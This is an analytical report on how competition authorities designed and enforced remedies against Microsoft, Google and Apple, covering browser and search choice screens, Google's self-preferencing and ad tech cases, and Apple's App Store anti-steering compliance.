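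The evaluators made 18 non-binding recommendations. Several would give prohibition decisions features that commitment decisions already have, including market tests and an easier way to appoint trustees. In complex cases, the Commission could rule on the infringement first and decide on the remedy later, which would leave more time to design it. Firms would have to report on how they are complying, even when a decision only orders them to stop the infringement. The evaluators would also drop the rule that the Commission may impose a structural remedy only if no behavioural remedy would be equally effective, or if an equally effective behavioural remedy would burden the firm more. The sample included only two purely structural remedies, so the case for this change rests mostly on general reasoning.

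They also want the Commission to make more use of interim measures, temporary orders that stop the suspected conduct while a case continues. Kar and colleagues point out that these give firms less reason to drag out an investigation. By March 2025 the Commission had issued them only once under the 2003 regulation, against Broadcom. To do so, the Commission has to show a risk of serious and irreparable harm and follow a procedure as burdensome as the one for a prohibition decision.

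Simmons & Simmons' *EC study advocates for faster and more efficient EU antitrust remedies* (2025) warns of hindsight bias, since a case that looks slow today may have needed that time to protect the firm's right to defend itself. This is a fair objection to the advice on speed but a weaker one to the ratings, because the evaluators judged each remedy by the objective the Commission had set at the time.

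The evaluators would also encourage commitments in suitable cases. Their figures on speed support this better than their ratings of effectiveness, since they rated only two of the six offered remedies fully effective. The idea has nonetheless reached the planned revision of the regulation. The European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* page lists a public consultation from July to October 2025 and a workshop that December. According to ICLE, a law and economics research centre, the consultation proposed making commitments and interim measures faster and easier. In *Effective enforcement of antitrust proceedings* (2025), the European consumer organisation BEUC asked for the law to specify more clearly which remedies are available. Faster commitments could help in cases like Rambus, provided competitors still get at least a month to criticise the firm's draft.

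## Do choice screens built by the dominant firm change what people use?

The evaluators' sample left out one of the Commission's best-known commitment decisions, in which Microsoft promised to show Windows users a screen for choosing a browser. Google and Apple have since built choice screens too. In the cases researchers have measured, these screens have usually cut the dominant firm's market share by about two percentage points or less, although at least one small rival has gained a lot.

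### Microsoft's browser screen

The European Commission suspected that Microsoft gave its browser, Internet Explorer, an unfair advantage over other browsers by building it into Windows. The choice screen was Microsoft's idea, and *Choice Screen Auctions* (Ostrovsky, 2020) recounts that the company had unsuccessfully proposed one to the US Department of Justice in 1999. In December 2009 the Commission made a similar offer from Microsoft binding until 2014.

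Microsoft first planned to list the five leading browsers alphabetically by maker, which would have put Apple's Safari first, although few Windows users had it. IT World Canada reported that several rivals objected. The final commitments required a random order each time the screen appeared.

In February 2010, as Microsoft began to roll out the screen, the Slovak technology site DSL.sk found that the order of the browsers was not random. Rob Weir (2010), in *Doing the Microsoft Shuffle*, ran the code 10,000 times in Internet Explorer to check. Each browser should have come last 20% of the time, but Internet Explorer came last 50% of the time. Google's Chrome appeared in the first three places 88% of the time, rather than the expected 60%.

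Microsoft's code sorted the browsers by comparing two at a time, as a program might alphabetize names, but it decided each comparison by a coin toss. Sorting methods rely on consistent results. If A comes before B and B before C, the program places A before C and may never compare them.

A simple sorting method shows how deciding each comparison by coin toss skews the odds. Suppose the program has already placed A and B and must insert C. It first compares C with whichever of the two is last, and half the time the coin leaves C at the end. Otherwise it compares C with the remaining item, so C finishes in the middle a quarter of the time and first a quarter of the time. A fair shuffle would give C a one-third chance of each place. Other sorting methods produce other biases, but none can give five browsers exactly equal chances, because a fixed number of coin tosses can produce odds such as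 a half or three eighths but never exactly one fifth.

The standard solution, known since 1938, is to draw one of the five browsers at random for fifth place, then one of the remaining four for fourth place, and so on. When Weir tested this method, each browser appeared in each place 19% to 21% of the time. He thought Microsoft had made a beginner's mistake rather than played a trick, and the mistake probably did not help the company, because its own browser often came last. Microsoft soon corrected the code, as ITPro's *Microsoft tweaks browser ballot* reported.

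Outsiders caught this fault quickly because anyone could load the web page and count. The next fault lasted much longer, from May 2011 to July 2012. The European Commission's press release on the case, *Antitrust* (2013), reports that Microsoft left the screen out of an updated version of Windows 7 during that period, and that 15 million users in the EU did not see it. The release says the failure was "detected and documented" in July 2012 but does not name who detected it. Internet News' *Microsoft Fined for Violating Browser Choice in Europe* (2013) reports that Microsoft disclosed the lapse that month.

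Microsoft blamed a "technical error", apologised and said it had taken steps to strengthen its software development, according to MSPoweruser's *European Commission Imposes €561 Million Fine On Microsoft For Technical Error*. The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million in March 2013, after giving it some credit for cooperating. Jones Day (2013), a law firm, put the fine at 1.02% of the company's annual turnover, about a tenth of the legal maximum. The fine was roughly €37 for each user who missed the screen.

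*The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)* (Vasquez Duque, 2025) reports that the screen cut Internet Explorer's share by about 2% at most, based on a comparison of Europe with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which had no such screen. The Commission called the screen "very successful" while it was running, because people had downloaded 84 million browsers through it by November 2010. But many of them might have downloaded another browser anyway, since Internet Explorer was losing users all over the world.

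### Google's auction

In its 2018 Android decision, the Commission found that Google had illegally required phone makers to preinstall its search app and its Chrome browser. In April 2019, Google introduced its first choice screens, which appeared when people opened its app store after an update. Users could add search engines and browsers from two lists of five, but Google's own apps stayed on the phone, as Decarolis, Li and Paternollo describe in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*.

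In March 2020 Google moved to a choice screen that people saw while setting up a new Android device. It offered Google and, normally, three other search engines chosen by auction. Google held a separate auction for each of 31 European countries every quarter. Each bidder named the price it would pay whenever a user picked it. The three highest bidders won places, and each paid the fourth-highest bid for every user who picked it. Google called the auction "a fair and objective method" of filling the screen.

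Because bidders paid for being picked and not for appearing on the screen, the auction favoured search engines that earned a lot from each user over those that many users wanted. Suppose, with invented figures, that three search engines compete for a single place next to Google:

| Search engine | Revenue from each user who picks it | Users who would pick it | Highest bid per pick | Highest bid per appearance |
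|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | 12% | $5 | $0.60 |
| B | $10 | 4% | $10 | $0.40 |
| C | $20 | 1% | $20 | $0.20 |

If bidders pay for each user who picks them, C wins, although hardly anyone wants it. C pays $10 per pick, the amount B bid, and Google keeps 99% of users. If bidders pay each time they appear on the screen, A wins and pays 40 cents per appearance, and Google keeps 88%.

In this example, Google would collect more from the auction by charging per appearance, 40 cents a screen instead of an average of 10 cents, but it would also lose 11 more users in every hundred. Charging per pick is therefore better for Google if each user it keeps is worth more than about $2.73.

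Ostrovsky showed that the problem is general. In his basic model, a search engine's popularity is independent of its revenue per user, and two search engines compete for one place on the screen. Users pick the winner 61% of the time on average if search engines pay per appearance, and 50% of the time if they pay per pick. The effect of adding bidders matters more than these exact percentages, which depend on the model's assumptions. More bidders push the 61% towards 100% but leave the 50% unchanged, because a bid per pick does not depend on how many people want the product.

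Ostrovsky then let each search engine trade popularity for revenue, for instance by showing more intrusive ads. Each divides a fixed amount of quality between pleasing users and earning money from them. Search engines that pay each time they appear on the screen devote half of it to popularity, however many rivals they face. Those that pay each time a user picks them devote only 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of bidders. That is a third with two bidders and a tenth with nine, so when search engines pay per pick, stronger competition for the screen makes the alternatives on it less attractive.

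The results of the 2020 auctions fit the model. Info.com, a little-known search engine, won a place in all 124, although its Android app had only around 100,000 installations worldwide and 74 user reviews. DuckDuckGo, which promises not to track its users, had over 10 million installations and the highest rating of the ten winners. DuckDuckGo won in every country in the first two rounds, but in only four in the third round and one in the fourth. It said the auction had priced it out because it chose not to make as much money as possible from each user. Ecosia, which spends its profits on planting trees, declined to bid at first and won only two auctions.

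After feedback from the Commission, Google announced in June 2021 that places on the screen would be free. From that September, about 18 months after the paid version began, the screen listed the five most popular search engines in each country, including Google, in random order, with up to seven others below them. Google could instead have kept the auction and fixed the rule by multiplying each bid by the chance that users would pick the bidder, much as search engines already ranked advertisements.

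### How far Google's share fell

Decarolis and colleagues estimated the effect of the Android screen by comparing changes in search engines' market shares with changes in countries where regulators had not acted. In their 2025 version, Google's share of mobile search fell by less than one percentage point in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and by over ten points in both Russia and Turkey.

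The Turkish and Russian cases don't establish that a better screen would have cut Google's share by ten points in the rest of Europe too. Turkey did not use a choice screen. It stopped Google from requiring or paying phone makers to make its search engine the exclusive default, and Huawei switched its phones to Yandex, a Russian search engine. Russia used a screen that all Android users could see, not just those with new phones. But Google also had to end its exclusive deals with phone makers there, and Yandex was already a strong competitor in its home market. Vasquez Duque argues that neither case shows what a choice screen can do by itself.

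In a 2023 draft, Decarolis and colleagues estimated that Google's share would have fallen by about three percentage points if every Android user had seen the choice screen, and by about the same amount if the most popular rival in each country had always appeared on it. They later revised the draft's main estimates, so these figures are only a rough guide. Even so, they suggest that Google's choices about which users saw the screen and which rivals appeared on it removed much of an effect that would have been modest anyway.

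### Apple and Google under the same duty

Since March 2024 the DMA has required browser choice screens on iPhones and Android phones, but Apple and Google designed them differently. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) tracked daily use of Mozilla's Firefox browser in the 27 EU countries and 43 others from 2022 to 2025. From 15 months after the rule took effect, Firefox had 113% more daily users on Apple's devices than it would have had without the screens, and 12% more on Android.

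Apple showed its screen to existing users when they opened Safari. At first they could put off the decision by pressing "Not Now". Apple later removed that button, required people to go through the full list, and put a newly downloaded browser in Safari's place in the row of apps at the bottom of the home screen. Google showed its screen mainly on new or reset devices and usually left Chrome in that row whatever the user picked.

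The number of people who saw the screens probably explains much of the gap. Akesson and colleagues roughly estimate that Firefox use rose by between 33% and 68% among Android users who had seen one. The timing also fits this explanation, since the rise began in the first month on Apple's devices but appeared gradually on Android as people bought new phones.

In comments on a British proposal for recurring choice screens, ICLE described the effects of the Microsoft and Android screens as modest and short-lived. Firefox's gains under the DMA, however, kept growing for more than a year.

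Firefox started from a small base, however. It averaged fewer than 900,000 daily users on Apple's devices across the EU over the four years. Akesson and colleagues also had no data on other browsers, so they could not say which browsers had lost users to Firefox.

Mozilla supplied the data, and two of the researchers work there, although Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* calls the team independent. Mozilla also says that people have picked Firefox on a DMA screen more than six million times, and that retention is five times higher among people who choose it this way. The higher retention may reflect the people more than the screen, since someone who deliberately picks a browser is likely to keep it. In *If at First Consumers Don't Switch, Regulate Again*, Radic (2026) accuses the DMA's supporters of respecting consumer choice only when they like the result. Radic contrasts their enthusiasm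 for Firefox's figures with their response when fewer than 1% of Meta's users chose its paid, ad-free subscription.

Overall market shares have barely changed. Vasquez Duque estimates that the DMA lowered Google's share of search by less than 1% and Chrome's share of browsing by less than 2.5%. Google still had over 90% of mobile search in 2025. This is compatible with Firefox's gains, because a browser that few people use can double its users without much effect on the leader's share.

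Apple and Google could settle some of these questions by publishing how many people see each screen and what they choose. The Commission's template for compliance reports asks for data on how users interact with choice screens. But Feasey, Monti and de Streel (2026) write in *Assessing and Improving the DMA's Impact* that the public versions of these reports contain little evidence of how people have responded to the DMA. Some gatekeepers told them that they did not consider it their job to collect such data.

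### A weak design or a real preference?

The difference between Apple's and Google's results shows that design matters. But a screen may also have little effect because people prefer the dominant product. The best way to tell which explanation is right is to have someone other than the dominant firm present the choice to users.

For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited American desktop users in spring 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, and 1,461 kept it until the experiment ended about two months later. The researchers randomly assigned participants who used Google to several groups.

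Researchers asked one group of 149 Google users which search engine they wanted as their default, then guided them through the settings. Only 1.2%, or about two people, switched to Microsoft's Bing. The exact figure is uncertain with so few people switching, but few Google users seem to have stayed only because switching was difficult. Among Bing users, 14% switched to Google when asked the same question.

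The researchers offered other Google users money to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose freely between the two. When offered $10, 58% switched, and a third of those stayed with Bing after the payments ended. In a follow-up survey, two thirds of those who stayed with Bing said it was better than they had expected. Many people who say they prefer Google have therefore not tried Bing recently enough to know. Their preference is real, but it rests partly on a low opinion of Bing that two weeks of use can change.

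Habit matters too. The researchers offered another group $10 to make Bing their default for two days and gave them no further instructions. Of those who accepted, 46% were still using Bing two months later. When the researchers asked people why they had kept Bing, 38% said they wanted to, and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

These results help explain why Google pays about $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and phones, even though so few people leave when offered a choice. Allcott and colleagues think the default works mainly by keeping people from trying anything else. A screen that asks people to choose before they have tried the alternatives does little to change that, even if it is designed fairly.

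They used the results to build a model of the American desktop market, in which Bing starts with 11%:

- A choice screen in Chrome raises Bing's share by 1.3 points.
- Making Bing the default in every browser raises it by 39 points, but leaves consumers worse off by the equivalent of $73 each a year, because many strongly prefer Google.
- Making Bing the default at first, and showing a choice screen after people have used it for a while, lowers Google's share by 15 points and leaves consumers about as well off as before.

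These studies are simulations with people who take online surveys for money, and behaviour on phones may differ. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes an experiment that includes iPhones. Some participants choose from a list of five search engines, others from the same list with Google last, and others from a list without Google.

Browsers may also differ from search engines. Akesson, Luca and colleagues (2023), in *Can browser choice screens be effective?*, tested browser choice screens in a study that Mozilla commissioned. According to Mozilla, 12,000 people in Germany, Spain and Poland set up a simulated Windows or Android device, and the researchers varied the screen's design, content and timing. In the control group, which got a preset browser, just over half expected to change it, according to Mozilla's summary. That suggests much more demand for a choice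 than Allcott and colleagues found among Google's search users. But people who tell a researcher that they expect to change a setting often don't do it, and nobody in the study had to use the device afterwards.

A fair choice screen would probably still leave Google far ahead in search. Of the options Allcott and colleagues modelled, requiring browsers to make a competitor the default reduced Google's market share most without making consumers worse off. A dominant firm is unlikely to propose such a requirement.

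## What happened when Google proposed how to stop favouring itself?

A search engine influences where people shop and book every time they use it, whereas a choice screen affects a user once. In its search results, Google shows its own services for shopping, flights, hotels and other subjects, which compete with companies such as the price comparison site Idealo and the travel site Booking.com. The European Commission began investigating in 2010 whether Google favoured these services. It has since found twice that Google did, and both times it left Google to design the changes.

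### Three links to rivals

Google first tried to settle. It made an offer in April 2013, and interested parties had a month to comment, according to JURIST's *Google to modify search displays in Europe in response to antitrust concerns* (2013). Google would label its own specialised results and add a small icon explaining them. It would also show links to three competing services beside the results that earned it money.

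Wolters Kluwer's *The Google Commitments* defended the offer by arguing that the Commission's concern was narrow. The Commission worried that users might not realise some links led to more of Google's own results, and might not notice links to other companies. Labels and links to rivals addressed both points. Critics wanted the remedy to send more people to Google's competitors, which is a much harder test to meet.

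Several of them paid for studies of what users would click on. In *Representative online study to evaluate the commitments proposed by Google*, Lewandowski and Sünkler (2021) report an experiment from the time of the negotiations, commissioned by a law firm. They showed 1,000 German internet users pages based on Google's own screenshots and asked what they would click on. For a camera search on a desktop computer, 593 people chose Google's shopping results and 358 chose ordinary results. The report is inconsistent about the other 49 clicks, which are listed under the rival links in one table, although no rival has any clicks in another. On a phone, the rivals got either four or 11 clicks. In a search for restaurants, they got one click on each type of device. No more than three people clicked on the explanatory icon in any task.

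The researchers then asked people to find a link to a competing service. Even after a second try, only 39% found one for cameras and about half found one for restaurants. This suggests that many people failed to recognise the links rather than disliked the companies behind them. But the sample instruction asked only for "a comparison shopping engine", which is a fair description of Google Shopping, so some answers counted as failures may have been reasonable.

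Google revised its offer in September 2013. FairSearch, a group of companies that lobbied against Google, then paid two American professors, David Hyman and David Franklyn, to survey 2,500 people in Britain. Search Engine Land's *Sponsored Study Argues Google's "Rival Links" Don't Drive Enough CTRs To Rivals* reports that the professors did not expect the revised offer to do much for consumer choice either. They also tested a page on which rival links looked like Google's and had equally good positions. CDRinfo reported that those links got far more clicks, but Google could have cancelled the gain by redesigning the rest of the page.

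All these studies had sponsors with an interest in the result, and the participants clicked on mock-ups without spending their own money. Google could have settled the question by testing the layout on real searches. The finding that appearance and position matter more than a label is still plausible, and Google partly accepted it in its third offer.

In its February 2014 offer, Google promised to display three rivals in a way comparable to its own service, and to apply the same principle when it changed its design. The European Commission's *Commission obtains from Google comparable display of specialised search rivals* (2014) announced that an "objective method" would determine which three appeared. The commitments would last five years, and a trustee would monitor them. Joaquín Almunia, then the competition commissioner, said he would accept the commitments because they gave users a real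 choice. Chilling Competition's *European Commission will accept Google's commitments* (2014) quoted him as saying it was "then up to them to choose the best alternative".

In some categories, including shopping, competitors would have had to bid for the three places. FairSearch complained that the offer would raise rivals' costs, and other critics called for another market test, according to Tech.eu's *Taming a search titan* (2014). Almunia went ahead without one and wrote to the companies that had complained. Their replies contained new arguments and data, and in September 2014 he withdrew his support. His successor, Margrethe Vestager, brought formal charges the following April.

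The episode took about a year and a half and changed nothing on Google's results pages. But it let outsiders examine the designs before they could become binding. If the Commission had accepted the first version, it would probably have been stuck for years with links that hardly anyone used.

### An auction that treats everyone equally

The Commission's 2017 decision fined Google €2.42 billion and gave it 90 days to start treating competing comparison shopping services the same as its own. Google kept the box of product pictures and prices at the top of its results, but let other comparison services bid to place retailers' products there. Google Shopping would bid too, as a separate business unit under the same rules.

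Equal rules produce unequal results when one bidder's parent company collects the money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a retailer pays a comparison service 60 cents per click. A rival service with other costs of 10 cents a click can afford to bid up to 50 cents, while Google Shopping, with other costs of 12 cents, can afford 48. The highest bidder wins the place and pays the second-highest bid.

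| What happens | Winner pays | Rival keeps | Google as a whole keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bid what they can afford, and the rival wins | 48 cents | 2 cents | 48 cents |
| Google Shopping bids 55 cents and wins | 50 cents | Nothing | 48 cents |
| Google Shopping bids only 20 cents, and the rival wins | 20 cents | 30 cents | 20 cents |

In the first case, the rival wins the click but pays nearly all its margin to Google. The closer the two services are in efficiency, the less the winner keeps. Adding more efficient bidders also reduces what the winner keeps.

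In the second case, Google Shopping bids more than it can afford and loses 2 cents on the click. But its 50-cent payment goes to another part of Google, so the company as a whole makes 48 cents, the same as if the rival had won. Google can therefore shut the rival out at no cost. Making Google Shopping cover its own costs would prevent this, but would not change the first case.

Google can reply that space at the top of a results page is valuable, that any business would expect to pay for it, and that nobody has to bid more than a click is worth. That is a reasonable defence of charging, but it makes the competitors customers of the company they are supposed to compete with. To judge whether the remedy worked, a regulator would need to know how much money the competitors kept after paying Google, as well as how often their offers appeared.

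Google measures the success of its approach in clicks. When it lost its final appeal in September 2024, it said the approach had generated billions of clicks for more than 800 comparison services. But a click on a product in the box normally takes the shopper to the retailer's website, so a comparison service could collect many clicks without gaining many visitors who might return directly.

Hyman and Franklyn returned to the subject with Rahmati in *Remedies for Self-Preferencing* (2026), which compared results pages in three European countries with those in the United States and simulated how people would respond to the differences. It found that the 2017 remedy clearly changed the layout and labels, and that this modestly increased clicks on rivals, with well-known brands gaining more. The remedies Google had proposed earlier had at most a modest effect, which other changes to the page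 could cancel out. FairSearch also helped pay for this study, though the findings are less damning than it might have liked. Because the study measured simulated clicks, it does not show how much business the comparison services gained.

### The same argument under the DMA

In 2017 the Commission had to show that Google's conduct could harm competition. Under Article 6(5) of the DMA, a gatekeeper may not rank its own services more favourably than similar ones from other companies, whatever the effect on the market. The rule applied to Google from 7 March 2024, the day Google submitted a report on its compliance measures. The Commission opened an investigation 18 days later.

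In its second report, a year later, Google maintained that its measures complied and confirmed that it had made no further changes, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026). On 19 March 2025, the Commission gave its preliminary view that Google was in breach. The final decision took another 16 months, so the case lasted about 28 months, more than twice the 12-month target.

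According to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission's test required it to establish that Google offers a service distinct from its search engine and displays it in search results, that other companies offer similar services that also appear there, and that Google treats its own more favourably.

The first step is the least obvious, because a search engine has to present its results somehow. The Commission decided that a group of results becomes a separate service if users can filter and compare offers there with a view to buying something, if they can do something unrelated to searching the web, such as translating a phrase, or if Google fills the space from a limited set of sources. Google's sports results meet the last condition because they rely mainly on data Google licenses from particular suppliers.

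Using this test, the Commission found that Google had favoured nine of its own services. Six help people buy or find things: the services for products, flights, trains, accommodation and local places, and Google Maps. The other three provide translation, sports results and games, including a version of solitaire that Google programmed.

The fine was €460 million, or 0.13% of the turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet. That is roughly €16 million for each month of the breach. Nobody has published an estimate of what Google earned by keeping its original layout for that long, but this is a small amount for a company of its size to pay for delay. The threat of further penalties is more serious, since Google had 60 days to comply or risk periodic payments of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover.

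The Commission ordered Google to treat other services fairly and to explain how it would do so. It did not prescribe a layout, although it could have opened a procedure to specify one, as it did for the search data Google must share with competitors. Google had already begun testing changes for shopping, hotels and flights. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) called these changes "substantial progress towards compliance". The €890 million includes a separate fine over Google's app store. The Commission was still assessing Google's plans for shopping advertisements and sports, and discussing how the decision should apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode, in which Google answers questions with AI-generated text.

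Google introduced its new European results pages on 8 September. Foo reports in *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results* that one specialised search service now appears prominently at the top, followed by two more with fewer details. A row of hotels, airlines or restaurants appears below them, without features such as live prices. Google's algorithm determines the order.

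Google was again offering places to three specialised services, as it had in 2014, but now they came first.

An earlier Google trial in 2026 had included live data from hotels and airlines, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Test Showing Vertical Search Services In EU*. Removing such features is one way to satisfy the Commission's test, because a plain list of links looks less like a separate service. It also makes the page less useful without improving any competitor's service.

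Google told Reuters that the changes were the largest reduction in quality in its search engine's history, and that tests with millions of European users had shown a high level of dissatisfaction. Google may be right, but Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* that all the figures behind these claims are Google's own.

One of Google's two main defences is that it could not find out what the Commission wanted. In a response to a consultation, Google (2025) reported making more than 40 submissions on possible solutions under Article 6(5) and holding over 300 meetings with companies affected by them. So although its compliance report was unchanged, Google was proposing alternatives while it kept the existing design in place. Each side can blame the other for the delay, which benefited only Google.

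The second part is that helping comparison services hurts the businesses they list. A hotel wants guests to book on its own website, where it pays no commission to a site like Booking.com. When Google gives more space to booking sites, it has less for the hotels. Google said in 2025 that hotels, travel services and restaurants had lost "up to 30%" of their online traffic since the DMA took effect. By September 2026 it was citing a 30% drop in free traffic from people booking directly. The first figure is a maximum and refers to online traffic in general. Neither figure measures lost bookings, because some customers will have booked the same hotel through a booking site, with the hotel paying a commission.

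The businesses themselves share the concern. On the day of the decision, rail, airline and hospitality groups warned in CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) that Google's solutions could "structurally favour online intermediaries". They supported the finding against Google but objected to the way it might comply. A design that satisfies the comparison services can therefore still be poor, and a regulator needs to consult others besides the companies most likely to complain about favouritism.

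### Advertising technology

Google faces a similar accusation over advertisements on other companies' websites. When someone opens a news site, the publisher's ad server offers the space on the page, an exchange auctions it, and advertisers bid through buying tools. Google owns major products at all three stages. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for illegally favouring its own products.

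The Commission took the preliminary view that only selling part of the business would end Google's conflicts of interest (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*), but it asked Google to propose a solution first. The plan Google submitted that November did not include a sale. Google offered instead to let publishers set different minimum prices for different bidders, and to make its tools work better with competitors' tools.

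An American court was considering the same question. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema had ruled that Google illegally held monopolies in ad servers for publishers and in ad exchanges, and had tied the two products together. On 2 September 2026 she refused to order a sale, which she considered "neither realistic nor needed", according to Kirkwood (2026), in *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?* The two sides had asked for very different remedies:

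| Issue | US government and states | Google | Judge's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad exchange | Sale | No sale | No sale |
| Publisher ad server | Sale | No sale | No sale |
| Working with competitors' tools | Required | Offered | Required |
| Length of the remedies | 15 years | 6 years | 6 years |

Google got its way on ownership and duration. But it must make both products work with Prebid, software that lets publishers offer their ad space to several exchanges at once, and drop a rule that prevented publishers from setting a higher minimum price for Google's exchange than for others. It cannot bring back "Last Look", which let Google see the best competing bid and beat it by a penny. Publishers will be able to take their data to another ad server.

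*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) criticises the judge's refusal to order a sale but calls the conduct remedies a good first step. Most of these remedies were uncontroversial because the government and Google had proposed similar ones. The judge rejected nearly all the proposed protections against retaliation. She also did not require Google's buying tool for large advertisers to share data or work with competitors.

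The government had presented evidence that whenever Google dropped one unfair practice, it found another way to favour itself. This is the main weakness of a list of banned practices, and a sale would have removed much of Google's motive for doing this. Brinkema thought a sale would be too complex, and pointed out that the government had not found a buyer. Her order does include a broader rule that Google's main buying tool must not favour Google's other advertising products. That could catch new tactics, but Google and the Department of Justice still have to work out some of the details. Journal du Net's *Procès Google adtech* (2026) reports that a technical committee will monitor compliance and that the court could extend the remedies.

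The ruling does not bind the Commission, but it makes a forced sale harder to justify. EU law still favours behavioural remedies, and Google can now point to a court that examined much the same conduct and chose them. If those remedies fail in the United States, the Commission will have better evidence for a sale, but Google would keep the business in the meantime.

The wait costs Google little. Campaign groups calculate that Google has taken in about €288 million a day in the EU since the fine, according to Euractiv's *Un an après, l'UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement* (2026). At that rate the fine equals about ten days of revenue, although that revenue comes from more than advertising technology. In March 2026 the Commission extended Google's deadline for putting its measures in place, to give itself time to study the plan properly. In early September the Commission said its case remained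 independent of the American one, and gave no date for a decision.

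## How did Apple comply with orders to open its app store?

Google's disputes with the Commission over search were mainly about page layout, but Apple's have also been about price, because its App Store takes a commission of up to 30% on digital goods bought inside iPhone apps. Authorities in the Netherlands, the United States and the EU have each ordered Apple to let developers use or advertise other ways to pay. Apple has allowed this each time, but has also charged developers for it.

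### Dating apps in the Netherlands

In August 2021 the Dutch competition authority, ACM, ordered Apple to let dating apps offer Dutch customers other payment systems. Apple faced a penalty of €5 million for every week it failed to comply, up to €50 million. In January 2022 Apple announced that dating apps could use other systems, but developers had to build a separate version of the app for the Netherlands. In February it set a 27% commission on the payments, three percentage points below its usual rate.

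ACM decided that Apple was still not complying, and by late March, after ten weeks, the penalties had reached the maximum. Further delay would have cost Apple nothing unless ACM set a new penalty. Under pressure, Apple then dropped the demand for a separate app and loosened other conditions. In June ACM accepted that Apple now met its requirements, with the 27% commission still in place.

### How Apple chose its American rules

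Epic lost most of its American case. The district court rejected its antitrust claims and let Apple go on requiring developers to use Apple's payment system for purchases inside an app. Epic won on steering, which means telling users about offers outside the app store. The court held that Apple's ban on steering kept customers from making an informed choice and broke California's unfair competition law. Apple appealed, and the court's September 2021 order against the ban took effect only in January 2024.

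In May 2023, Apple examined two ways to comply with the order, according to Judge Smith's opinion for the appeals court in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (2025). The first had no commission but strictly limited what links could say, how they could look and where they could appear. The second lifted most of those limits and charged a 27% commission. After studying how each would affect its revenue, Apple combined the 27% commission with the restrictions from the first proposal.

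The commission applied to whatever a customer bought within seven days of following a link. The main restrictions were these:

- A link could not look like a button. Any shape around it had to match the background of the page, which made the shape invisible.
- Developers had to use one of five templates, with phrases such as "Lower price offered".
- The link could appear only once in the app, and never on a page where customers could buy through Apple.
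- The link could not log customers in automatically, so they had to do it themselves on the developer's website.
- Before the website opened, a warning told customers that Apple took no responsibility for how private or secure their purchase would be.

Apple's staff discussed how to make the warning "scarier". They chose the phrase "external website" because it "sounds scary", and used the developer's name instead of the app's to make the screen "even worse".

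Apple defended the 27% rate with a report from a consulting firm, Analysis Group. The report is dated January 2024, but the documents suggest that Apple had picked the rate by July 2023. The district court called Apple's reliance on the report a sham. A regulator who saw the report without the evidence of when Apple picked the rate might have found it persuasive.

### What a link was worth to a developer

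The three-point discount can be smaller than the fee the developer pays someone else to process the card. On a $10 sale inside the app, Apple takes $3.00 and the developer keeps $7.00. If the sale goes through a link and the processor charges 2.9% plus 30 cents, a common American rate, Apple takes $2.70 and the processor takes 59 cents, which leaves the developer with $6.71.

Some customers also give up on the way to the website. Apple called this "breakage" and calculated that, above a certain level, developers would lose more by using links than by paying the full commission. The table shows the combined effect of the two obstacles, using the same processor and invented breakage rates.

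| How 100 customers try to make a $10 purchase | Customers who give up because of the link | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the app, 30% commission | 0 | $700 |
| Through a link, 27% commission | 0 | $671 |
| Through a link, 27% commission | 10 | $604 |
| Through a link, no commission | 10 | $847 |
| Through a link, no commission | 30 | $659 |

With a 27% commission, the developer loses money on the link even if every customer completes the purchase, so a better design could not have made it profitable. At this processor's rates, the link would make money only on sales above $300, where the fixed 30-cent fee hardly matters.

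Without a commission, the developer earns more by using a link unless more than about a quarter of customers abandon the purchase. Design restrictions can therefore make even a commission-free link not worth using, if they drive away enough customers. A regulator who negotiated away only the commission, or only the restrictions, could still have ended up with links that no sensible developer would use.

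A developer might accept a small loss per sale to get a direct relationship with its customers, or might hope to attract more customers with lower prices. Few developers seem to have thought this worthwhile. The district court found no evidence that any had sent customers to its own payment page and paid Apple the 27% commission.

### What the courts changed

When the district court held Apple in contempt on 30 April 2025, it kept its original order in force and added six detailed restrictions. It also referred Apple and one Apple officer for criminal investigation. In December the appeals court upheld the contempt finding but sent parts of the remedy back to the district court.

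| Apple's rule | District court, April 2025 | Appeals court, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 27% commission | No commission at all | Apple may charge an amount the judge approves |
| Invisible buttons and set phrases | Developers choose the style and wording | Upheld, but Apple may enforce its usual content standards |
| No links where customers buy | Developers choose the place | Upheld, but Apple may stop a link from being more prominent than its own |
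| Alarming warning | Neutral message only | Upheld |
| No automatic login | Apple must allow it | Upheld |
| No links for apps in Apple's video and news programmes | Apple must allow them | Sent back for more findings |

Within weeks, the April order had led Spotify and Amazon's Kindle to add links to their American apps and Fortnite to return to the App Store. Nothing comparable had happened in the more than 15 months that Apple followed its own reading of the original order. The new order specified exactly what developers could do, and they no longer had to pay for it.

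But a court can also make mistakes when it designs the compliance mechanism itself. The April order left developers free to display their own link in large type and Apple's payment option in tiny type. The appeals court thought this would replace one obstacle to informed choice with another. Apple must now let developers use at least the same fonts, sizes and positions that it uses itself, but need not let them use more prominent ones.

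The appeals court objected to banning all commissions mainly because of the limits on civil contempt. A civil contempt sanction must either compensate the other side or push the offender to comply, and the offender must be able to end it by complying. Apple could not end the permanent ban that way. The ban also went beyond the original harm, which was that customers lacked information about other ways to pay. A small commission would not take that information away from them.

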